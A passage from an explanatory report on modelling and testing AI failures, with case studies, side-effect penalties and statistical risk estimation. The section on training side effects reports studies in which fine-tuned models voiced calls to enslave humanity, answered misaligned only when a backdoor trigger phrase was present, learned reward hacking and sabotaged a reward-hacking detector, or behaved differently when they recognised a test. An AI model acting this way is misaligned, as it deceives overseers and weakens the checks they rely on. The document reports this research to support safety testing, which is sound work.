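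The finding that most incidents were unintentional also depends on how Hoffmann classifies them. She regards intent as a spectrum from unforeseeable accidents through negligence to reckless disregard of obvious harm. Outsiders rarely know what a developer considered, so she counts incidents as unintentional unless there is evidence otherwise. This rule is reasonable, but it counts some incidents caused by reckless companies as unintentional.

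### Arkansas home care

Hoffmann's clearest example of an AI failure comes from Arkansas, where the state pays for carers to help disabled people at home. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed. In January 2016 the state handed that decision to an algorithm. A nurse still asked the questions, but software used about 60 of the answers to sort each person into a category, and the state set the number of hours for each category. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not changed.

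The software contained mistakes. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes, and its programmers had coded cerebral palsy wrongly. CSET reports incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the people in the programme. But the algorithm's main designer, Brant Fries, regarded the version without diabetes as a defensible choice, which New York had also made.

Several people and institutions stood between the software and the person in the wheelchair, and each could in principle have stopped the harm:

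| Possible check | Why it did not work, or worked late |
|---|---|
| The nurse, who could see the person's condition | The nurse had no power to change the result |
| The state agency and the vendor, which received complaints | Neither inspected the software until a lawsuit forced them to |
| Individual appeals | By one count before the ruling in federal court, nine of 196 people had won, most of them on procedural grounds |
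| The courts | They stopped the cuts, but only after people had lost care |

The nurse's discretion would have been the earliest place to break the causal chain, but the state could not simply restore it. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* reports that a federal Medicaid official told Arkansas her agency would not approve a subjective method such as professional discretion. An analyst who included only the software, the nurse and the patient in the chain would miss this federal constraint.

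Tech Policy Press' *Automation and the Fight for Care* points out that a person who wins an appeal gets the hours back, but the algorithm stays the same for everybody else. Appeals also didn't reveal the cause, which emerged in federal court when a lawyer asked Fries to work out one plaintiff's category by hand and the result differed from the software's. That check took one person part of a day. If the agency had done the same check on a few dozen files before the launch, it could have found the mistakes before anyone lost care.

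Seven people in the programme also sued in a state court in January 2017. They alleged that the new method had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to the summary in Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Within two weeks, the judge stopped the reductions for these seven. In May 2018 he barred the method statewide until the agency adopted it properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. He ruled this way because the agency had not given proper notice of the change, and he did not decide whether the algorithm gave people the right hours.

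The coding mistakes explain only part of the harm. According to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyer, about 4,000 of 8,000 people faced cuts. If the missing diabetes rule affected 19% of the 8,000, it accounts for at most some 1,500 of the cuts, and the cerebral palsy mistake affected hundreds more. The remaining cuts came from the algorithm working as designed and from the hours the state assigned to each category. In one case, an assessor correctly recorded no foot problems for a person whose foot had been amputated, which lowered the person's score. Fixing only the code would have left most of the harm in place, so Arkansas is a case of integration harm as well as AI failure.

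The dispute continued after the state stopped using the algorithm. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a later suit over cuts in the same programme, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case* (2023).

### English tests in Britain

In February 2014 a BBC documentary exposed organised cheating at two English test centres, where fluent speakers took the speaking test in place of visa applicants. ETS, the American organisation that ran the test, then used voice recognition software to search its recordings for the same voice under several names. It reviewed 58,458 British tests from 2011 to 2014 and declared 97% invalid or questionable, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the response to cheating in English language tests* (2019).

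Two ETS staff members had to agree before a test flagged by the software counted as invalid. The reviewers called 58% of all the tests invalid and 39% questionable, according to The PIE News' *Innocent students may have been wrongly removed by UK Home Office*. These figures add up to the full 97% that the software had flagged, so the reviewers judged none of the flagged tests genuine.

ETS passed its results to the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which was the next possible check on them. The ministry lacked the expertise to validate the results and did not at first ask an expert about the voice evidence, but it started cancelling visas. The immigration minister announced that as many as 45,000 students might have obtained certificates by fraud. Civil Service World's *Home Office may have deported innocent students after English test scandal* reports that this number also came from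 ETS and that the ministry had not verified it. According to The Independent, almost 34,000 students were accused, and the ministry removed more than 2,400 from the country. They also lacked the last possible check, a proper right to challenge the decision.

Hoffmann attributes the reviewers' decisions to automation bias and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence is indirect because she doesn't know whether the reviewers were experts or had any training. The figures would look the same if ETS had given its staff no way to clear a flagged test. More careful reviewers would help if bias was the cause, but fixing the second problem would take a different procedure.

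A 97% rate alone doesn't prove that the software was wrong. The National Audit Office concluded that widespread cheating had clearly taken place, but that the authorities may have wrongly accused some people and unfairly removed them. Highly fluent speakers had taken 49% of the invalid tests, as expected if stand-ins had sat them. Other scores were harder to explain by the known methods of cheating, and the Home Office had not investigated them.

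CSET describes the software as flagging tests throughout three years of use, but the audit office's timeline shows a single review in 2014 of tests from the previous years. The difference matters for prevention because ETS had all the recordings before it accused anyone. It could have mixed in recordings from people whose identity was certain and counted how many of those recordings its software and staff rejected.

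Reviewers can also have good reason not to overrule a machine. NarxCare, a tool used by American doctors and pharmacists, gives each patient a risk score for opioid misuse. Its maker stresses that the score should only inform a decision. But many states require doctors to consult the tool, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences follow the score, and patients in severe pain go without medicine. Training doctors to be more sceptical of the score would change little while they still face this legal risk.

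Hoffmann finds no reliable solution even where the problem is psychological. In some experiments, explaining a system's output made people's biases worse. People who know little about AI rely on it more, but those who know a lot may distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate. Human supervisors also tire of watching a system that seldom errs, as the operator did in the Tempe crash.

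A more recent testing error shows how an effect can shrink on its way to a harm. In June 2026 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, fined Cambridge English £875,000 over a computer that had marked IELTS language tests wrongly from 2023 to 2025. The computer compared answers with a fixed list and used no machine learning, but one can trace its errors in the same way:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Tests taken in the period | 7.7 million |
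| Responses marked wrongly | 93,865 |
| Candidates with a wrong listening or reading result | 62,794 |
| Candidates whose overall score changed after correction | 21,717 |
| Affected candidates who took the version for British visas | 1,108 |

Nearly all the changes to the overall score were half a point on a scale from 0 to 9, and most were upwards. Half a point makes no difference to many candidates, but it decides whether some get into university. Ofqual can't tell how many of the 1,108 used the result to apply for a visa. The company could count its wrong marks exactly, but counting the people harmed by them would require records held by universities and immigration offices.

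### Schedules at Starbucks

Starbucks introduced software that assigned employees' shifts based on expected customer numbers. Workers' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their weekly hours varied dramatically. CSET finds it unlikely that the company wanted to cause them hardship, but the tool prioritized savings and did not account for workers' need for predictable hours and income.

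This harm can occur even when every output is correct. Suppose the software correctly predicts a quiet Tuesday and a busy Thursday, and on Monday it moves a worker's shift from Tuesday to Thursday. The café has enough staff on both days, but the worker has paid for childcare on Tuesday and has none on Thursday. A better forecast would make such moves more frequent, so improving the model is the wrong fix. The company could instead set schedules two weeks ahead, guarantee a minimum number of hours, or let workers refuse late changes.

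Integration harm can also reach people who have never heard of the system. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire. A 2024 evaluation, which Hoffmann summarises, found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers answering alerts were not available for emergency calls, so callers, even in other parts of the city, waited longer for the police, and officers made fewer arrests.

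The Chicago case is also hard to fit within the definition of AI harm. Statistics can show that callers as a group waited longer, but no single caller can prove that the police would have arrived in time without ShotSpotter. That leaves no specific incident for journalists to report or victims to complain about. The deploying organisation therefore has to monitor the service that shares staff, money or time with the new system, and record that service's usual performance before the launch.

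People may know that an AI agent has harmed them but not whose agent it was. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes a misconfigured agent that checks prices so often that it overwhelms another company's service. That company can't tell from the traffic which account is behind the agent. The firm that hosts the underlying model can see the account but has no view of the damage. A failure model for such an agent should include a way for outsiders to reach its operator, because otherwise nobody who notices the harm can stop it.

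### Why an objective causes side effects

The scheduling software illustrates a general property of objectives. Suppose that the state of the world has two parts, *x*, which the objective measures, and *y*, which it leaves out:

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*)

If an objective includes *x* but not *y*, two outcomes with the same *x* get the same score, however different their *y*. The system will change *y* whenever doing so improves *x* even slightly. At Starbucks, *x* would be the wage bill and *y* the steadiness of a worker's hours. If moving a shift at a day's notice saves one dollar, software that minimises the wage bill will move it.

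Amodei and colleagues expected such side effects to be harmful on average, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, and a random change is more likely to spoil this arrangement than to improve it. They also noticed that very different tasks share the same side effects. A robot that paints and a robot that cleans should both leave the furniture standing. This suggested adding one general penalty to every objective instead of listing everything that each robot must not break:

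score = *R* − λ · *d*(*s*, *b*)

Here *s* is the state the system brings about, *b* is a baseline, *d* measures the difference between them, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box across a room. It earns 10 points for delivering the box, minus one for every second it takes. The short route takes four seconds and knocks over a vase, and the long one takes six seconds. Let *d* be the number of objects that the robot has disturbed, including the box:

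| Option | *R* | Objects disturbed | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Long route | 4 | 1 | 3 | **1** | −1 |
| Short route | 6 | 2 | **4** | 0 | −4 |

With a small penalty the robot still breaks the vase, and with a large one it does not work at all. Only values of λ between 2 and 4 give the result the designer wants, and another room would need different values.

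### The choice of baseline

The baseline *b* is harder to choose than λ. If *b* is the room as it was at the start, the obvious choice, the robot loses points for every change, whoever makes it. It therefore scores better if it stops a colleague from taking her coat.

Amodei and colleagues therefore considered comparing the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. The colleague would have taken her coat in either case, so the robot has no reason to interfere. But doing nothing can also cause harm, since a robot that suddenly stops all its motors while holding a heavy box will drop it. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a cautious routine already known to be safe as the baseline, but this requires someone to have such a routine for the task.

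Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind found another problem with the do-nothing baseline in 2018. In their example, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the edge. The vase would have smashed if the robot had done nothing, so an intact vase departs from the baseline and incurs a penalty. The robot can avoid the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and her colleagues proposed comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the robot has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves it intact, so the robot no longer avoids a penalty by putting it back.

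This repair can leave bad effects in place. Suppose the robot opens a window to clean it and rain starts to come in. If the baseline resets at every step, leaving the window open counts as doing nothing, so the robot has no reason to close it. The original baseline has a different problem, which is that it makes the robot undo good effects. To choose correctly between them, the designer has to know which effects people want, but the penalty was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

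The measure *d* raises similar difficulties. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan can be described as either constant or constantly changing. They also discuss limiting a robot's influence over its surroundings, so that it doesn't bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it plans to use the water elsewhere. One existing measure of influence counts how many different results an agent can choose between. By that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes gives its owner little influence, because it can only be on or off.

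Later researchers replaced the count of changed objects with a measure of lost possibilities. Krakovna's group penalised actions that put states of the world out of reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues instead gave the agent a set of additional goals and penalised any change in its ability to achieve them:

penalty = average over goals *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, do nothing)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is how well the agent could still achieve goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*. If one of the goals is to have a vase on the table, smashing the vase lowers *Q* for that goal from 1 to 0, while walking past it doesn't change *Q*. In 2020, Turner's group tested this on SafeLife, a computer game in which an agent can easily wreck the patterns around it. Using even one randomly generated additional goal prevented many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

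These experiments took place in small simulated worlds, where a program can calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing. An agent that sends emails and edits files has no such simulator, and nobody can list everything that its emails might change. The idea of lost possibilities can still help someone writing a failure model, even without the formula. Permanently deleting a scan makes it impossible to return the archive to its earlier state, whereas moving the scan to cheaper storage does not. This gives the hospital group a reason to restrict deletion even before anyone knows which files matter.

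When a system affects people's lives, the choice of baseline also determines whose interests the system protects. Starbucks could have penalised every departure from last month's schedule. Workers with regular shifts would have gained, but the same penalty would have kept workers with too few hours from getting more. Amodei and colleagues concede that people have no reason to avoid a side effect that everybody likes. A measure of change is only a proxy for harm to others, which is what matters.

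### Side effects of training

Training can have side effects too, even before a system is used. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples to teach it a particular task. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that such narrow training can change a model's behaviour on subjects absent from the examples.

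Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without disclosing it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including dangerous advice and statements that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

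The comparison models help to locate the cause:

| Training examples | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Flawed code, supplied without a warning | About 20% misaligned answers |
| Secure code | None |
| The same flawed code, but the user asks for it for a security class | Almost none |
| Flawed code only when the request contains a trigger phrase | Misaligned answers almost only when the trigger is present |

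The security class examples used the same code and changed only the request, so flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The effect depended on examples in which the assistant was harming a user who trusted it. The model with the trigger is more worrying for a tester, who would find nothing wrong without knowing the phrase.

Reward hacking occurs by accident, unlike training a commercial assistant on sabotaged code. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied it in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early with the signal for success so that the tests appear to have passed. They then used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, to train the model on programming tasks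 from Anthropic's own training that were open to these tricks.

At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also misbehaved more on tests of other behaviour that nobody had trained it to show, such as deception and cooperation with malicious people. In one test, the researchers had it work on a program for detecting reward hacking. It tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, and its detectors were on average 65% as effective as those of a model that had not learned to cheat.

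As in the security class result, the context of the cheating made a large difference. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks, it still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Ordinary safety training on conversations was less effective. The model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

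The researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks worked, so these results show what reward hacking can lead to, but not how often it does so in normal training. For a failure model, the results describe a sequence of events that a team can interrupt at several points. A faulty test program rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat, the habit spreads to other work, and a safety tool that the model helped to write misses the next case. The earliest way to interrupt this sequence is to repair the test program. The change of instructions comes later and leaves the cheating in place, but it limits how far the damage spreads.

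The spread appears to be real but far from universal. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced the GPT-4o result and then tested 12 open models from four families, with between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They repeated the training with different random starting points and evaluated more than a million answers. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned consistently, and larger models were more susceptible. Twelve models are too few to estimate a general rate, but the correlation with size is a reason not to rely on tests of a small model before training a large one.

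Misalignment also appeared late, after the models had nearly finished learning the task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. Early stopping works less well when the training data are close to the behaviour that developers want to protect. When models were trained on medical examples, it prevented a spread to general untruthfulness in only 67% of cases.

A gentler training schedule may not help. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different schedules on one narrow task. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none that stayed better aligned without fitting the training examples less closely. They also found that some questions drew much worse answers than others. They could use a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If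 this holds more widely, a team could choose the test questions most likely to draw misaligned answers, instead of relying on a general set to include them.

Researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful persona that the model already contains, the model may pick up the intent that the examples imply, or the effect may come from the training process itself. Studies have used such different models and methods that nobody can yet test these explanations against each other.

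The measured rates are also uncertain. In most of these experiments, another AI model grades the answers, and a cut-off determines which grades count as misaligned. The paper cites evidence that grading identical answers with a different grader or cut-off shifts the rate substantially. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish a model that has become malicious from one that has become worse at answering. If the hospital group fine-tunes its agent on old deletion decisions, it should therefore ask the model the same unrelated questions before and after, grade both sets of answers with the same grader and cut-off, and measure general ability separately.

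## Estimating how likely a failure is, and testing for it

The simplest way to estimate a risk is to multiply the likelihood of the harm by its severity, so a system that causes three injuries a year at £20,000 each has an expected cost of £60,000 a year. Many small harms and one catastrophe can give the same result, so a failure model should also record likelihood and severity separately.

### Event trees and fault trees

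Most files that the hospital group's agent deletes by mistake will never hurt anyone. To estimate how many will, an analyst can draw an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where the outcome could still change. These figures for one wrongly deleted scan are invented:

| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| A doctor later needs the scan | 5% |
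| No copy exists elsewhere | 80% |
| The patient gets the wrong treatment | 25% |

Multiplying the probabilities along this path gives 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.01, so one lost scan in 100 harms a patient. Another 3% of lost scans cause a delay but no wrong treatment. In 1% of cases a copy is found, and in the remaining 95% nobody ever needs the scan.

Each step's probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. For example, perhaps 80% of all patients have no copy of their scans elsewhere, but those who need an old scan may have attended several hospitals, so fewer of them would lack a copy. Using the 80% figure would then overstate the risk.

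A fault tree works backwards from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If a failure needs two independent causes at once, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. If either cause is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). Suppose the archive can lose an unopened scan in two ways this year:

- The agent selects it (20%) and a manager approves the deletion (90%), which gives 18%.
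- The disk fails (1%) and so does its backup (1%), which gives 0.01%.

The total is 1 − 0.82 × 0.9999, or 18.01%, so better disks would make almost no difference.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a review led by the research organisation SaferAI, recommends that developers base their estimates on scenarios like these. It finds that published estimates for AI mostly measure what a model can do. A capability score is only an input to a risk estimate, which should be in units of likelihood and harm. An agent that recognises 99% of file types correctly might harm no patients or hundreds, depending on what happens to the other 1%. The review also criticises AI risk estimates for neglecting dependence between events. An analyst who used the figure for all patients in the event tree would make this mistake.

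SaferAI's researchers compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the remaining risks. The researchers consider current AI models too opaque for strong guarantees about how the models will behave, but a block on permanent deletions in the hospital group's storage system would not depend on the model. The comparison is a reason to try the approach with AI, though it can't show how much safer AI would become. Even in nuclear power and aviation, the researchers attribute only part of the improvement in safety to risk modelling.

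### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Teams that use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) often have no probabilities, so they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the failures that have the highest numbers first.

Suppose that one more point for severity means twice as much harm, and one more point for occurrence means that the failure happens twice as often. The hospital group compares two failures that staff would notice equally soon:

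| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes a transplant patient's file | 9 | 2 | 4 | 72 |
| The agent deletes an appointment letter, and a clerk has to retype it | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |

The team has wrongly ranked the letter above the transplant file. The transplant file is four points higher on severity, so losing it does 2⁴ = 16 times as much harm. It is three points lower on occurrence, so the loss happens 1/2³ = 1/8 as often. Its expected harm is therefore twice that of the letter.

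On these scales the team should have added the severity and occurrence scores, because each point stands for a doubling. The sums, 11 and 10, rank the two failures correctly. On many real scales, nobody has defined how much worse an 8 is than a 7, so neither the sum nor the product has a clear meaning. A team can avoid this problem by writing rough quantities instead of scores, such as "one to ten files a month" and "a patient needs another operation". It can also review every failure above a certain severity, however low its other scores.

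### What a clean test can rule out

A team that tests the agent before release may find no failures at all. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that all *n* tests come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in this rule, known as the rule of three, comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI safety tests and credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

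Suppose that the hospital group's agent deletes 2 million files a month:

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Wrong deletions a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 518,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 6 million | 0.00005% | 1 |

The first row uses the exact formula because 3/*n* is too rough for ten tests. If an agent makes no wrong deletions in 3,000 tests, that result is still compatible with up to 2,000 wrong deletions a month. To lower that bound to one a month, the team would have to check as many files as the agent deletes in three months.

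*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) considers a rule that lets an agent act unattended after ten clean approvals. Ten clean runs can't rule out a failure rate of 26%, but 26% is an upper bound, not an estimate. If we start by assuming that every failure rate is equally plausible, the chance of failure on the eleventh run is 1 in 12, or about 8%. Even at a failure rate of only 0.5% per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once.

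The same paper warns that tests in which a person approves each action can hide the agent's mistakes. If a records manager rejects the bad deletions and the team counts only the approved ones, a run with no errors reflects the manager's judgment rather than the agent's. The team should record what the agent proposed before anyone corrected it.

A test that finds no failures is less reassuring when the failure is rare. Kaur compares two hypotheses, one with half the failure rate of the other, for a test of 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, finding no failures favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, because the test is likely to find no failures at either rate. Kaur examined eight test suites and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too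 small for rare, catastrophic ones.

### When failures cluster

In the hospital example, all of the agent's failures are children's scans, which are 0.05% of the files it deletes, or about 1,000 a month. A random sample of 3,000 deletions would contain 1.5 of these scans on average, but the chance that it contains none is

(1 − 0.0005)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22

So the test misses the category about 22% of the time. The team would need to sample about 6,000 files to cut this to 5%. If the category made up 0.001% of deletions, a sample of 3,000 would miss it 97% of the time.

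The rule of three still holds here, since the true rate of 0.05% is below the bound of 0.1%. But all the possible failures affect children, so it would be a mistake to assume they are spread evenly across all patients.

Clustering invalidates the bound when it makes the tests dependent on each other. If the 3,000 files come from the folders of 30 patients, and the agent handles each folder either well or badly throughout, the team has effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 10%. A sample from a hospital without a children's ward would be even worse, because it couldn't reveal the fault however many files it contained.

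Testers who sampled only the children's scans would find the fault at once, because the agent deletes every one it considers. Even if it got only half of them wrong, a sample of ten would reveal the fault 99.9% of the time. But testers can draw this sample only if someone has already thought of children's scans as a category to test.

The team can partly solve this problem by grouping files by facts it already has, such as file type, department and the patient's age, even if it doesn't know which of them matter. With 100 groups and 30 files from each, the same 3,000 tests would almost certainly catch a fault that affects most files in any one group. To estimate the overall failure rate, the team multiplies each group's failure rate by that group's share of all deletions and adds up the results. The estimates for individual groups are less precise, since 30 tests without a failure only put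 an upper bound of about 10% on a group's failure rate. Grouping also may not help if the fault depends on something the team didn't sort by, such as the software that made the scan.

The choice of test can matter more than the number of tests. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that triggers harmful behaviour in an unsafe model 90% of the time and in a safe one 10% of the time. A single attempt that triggers none is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts without a failure on a benchmark where the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts.

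### Do probabilities make sense for systematic failures?

All of these calculations treat failure as a matter of chance, yet the agent deletes an unopened scan every time it finds one. Engineers disagree about whether it makes sense to assign a probability to such a failure. Khlaaf rejects counting random breakdowns as a measure of AI safety, and civil aviation offers a precedent for this position. Its regulators set numerical limits for hardware, such as one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours, but the industry's software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities and instead require more rigorous development when a mistake would have worse consequences.

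Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a trained model can have a failure probability even if it always gives the same answer to the same input, because the inputs it receives vary by chance. Pai adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong, which is the same sum as the accident rate *R* for the hospital group's agent.

Pai, of NASA's Ames Research Center, applies this to a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A camera supplies 12 images during the approach, and the system confirms a sign if its model detects one in at least six of them. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in at most 1 in 5,000 taxi operations. If the model misses the sign in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of seven or more misses out of 12 is about 1 in 20,000,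 well within the limit.

But the 12 images show the same sign in the same light a moment apart. Suppose fog on the lens makes the model miss either all 12 or none. The model still misses 10% of images, but the system now misses one sign in ten, about 2,000 times as many as the calculation predicted. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements. To verify those requirements, engineers have to test the system on realistic sequences of images, because a detector could meet the requirement for single images and still miss far too many signs.

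The probability also holds only under the conditions assumed in estimating it. If the hospital group merges with a children's hospital, scans may rise from 0.05% to 5% of deletions, which would raise the failure rate a hundredfold even though the agent hasn't changed.

A failure rate is meaningful for a systematic failure if the team states which inputs it covers and how often they occur. The rate can help the team decide whether a known weakness is tolerable, but it does little to uncover a false assumption. The chance that the archive contains another category like children's scans that nobody has thought of is a different kind of probability, because it measures the team's own uncertainty. A failure model should record it as a judgement and name whoever made it.

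### Agents that vary from run to run

Many AI agents don't give the same answer every time, so one test per file isn't enough. For such an agent, *f*(*x*), which was either 0 or 1, becomes *q*(*x*), the probability that the agent handles file *x* wrongly:

*R* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *q*(*x*)

A file that the agent gets wrong 20% of the time will pass a single test 80% of the time, and five tests in a row 33% of the time.

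Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured such variation in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. They left out another 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with 20% probability.

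One of their 12 measures is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share *s* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*s* − 1)². An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 1, while an agent with a 60% chance of solving each task scores 0.04 over many attempts, although both succeed 60% of the time. The first agent is easier to make safe, because its owner can find the 40 tasks it fails and avoid giving it those tasks.

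Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many did worse when someone merely reworded the request. Recent models were better than earlier ones at judging how likely they were to be right, and they broke fewer rules. The most common rule violations on the airline tasks were wrong charges and refunds.

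Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score so that an average would not hide rare catastrophes. They tested models on two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and used another AI model to judge rule violations. The newest models tested date from mid-2026. The results do show that a developer can't infer reliability from a rising accuracy score.

Some failures appear only after thousands of attempts at the same input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

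Taking 10,000 samples for every input is impractical, so one method samples from a version of the model altered to be more prone to harm, then corrects for the difference. If the altered version gives a harmful answer half the time, and each of these answers is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original, the original's rate is 0.5 / 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. About 250 of 500 samples from the altered version would be harmful, whereas 500 from the original would probably include no harmful answers. The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for invented facts and flattery, which can occur without a malicious user. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so a hospital that rents a model over the internet can't use it.

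Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewordings could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. A team may therefore learn little about one wording from a precise estimate for another.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures that hadn't yet occurred in testing. For each query they estimated *q*, the probability of a bad answer, even if every answer so far had been good. They then looked at how the highest *q* grows with the number of queries. In their data, −log of the highest *q* tended to shrink by a constant factor with each tenfold increase.

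Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a bad answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If *q* is the chance of a bad answer, then −log *q*, using natural logarithms, has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a chance of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A developer could forecast this without having observed any bad answers.

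The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In the main misuse test, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Forecasts this precise are useful when the alternative is no estimate, but each one depends on only the ten highest values, so an unusual sample can distort it. The researchers extrapolated by a factor of at most a thousand and assumed that later queries would be of the same kind as the test queries.

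That assumption limits the method's use for the hospital group. If the sample contained no children's scans, *q* would be 0 throughout and there would be no trend to extrapolate. The method suits failures that become gradually more likely from one input to the next, and it can miss failures confined to a sharply bounded category.

A developer with an earlier version in use can instead test a new model on real past requests. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the final answer, had the new model write another, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases in the GPT-5 series. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of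 the time. On the categories that a set of deliberately difficult prompts also covered, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts.

The predicted rates were less dependable. For GPT-5.4, the method did no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the real service.

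Past conversations also have the advantage of not looking like tests. An AI model asked to tell the two apart classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from conventional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results on conventional tests would be too favourable.

Tests that use real traffic can still miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. They suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling, as the hospital group could do with groups of files.

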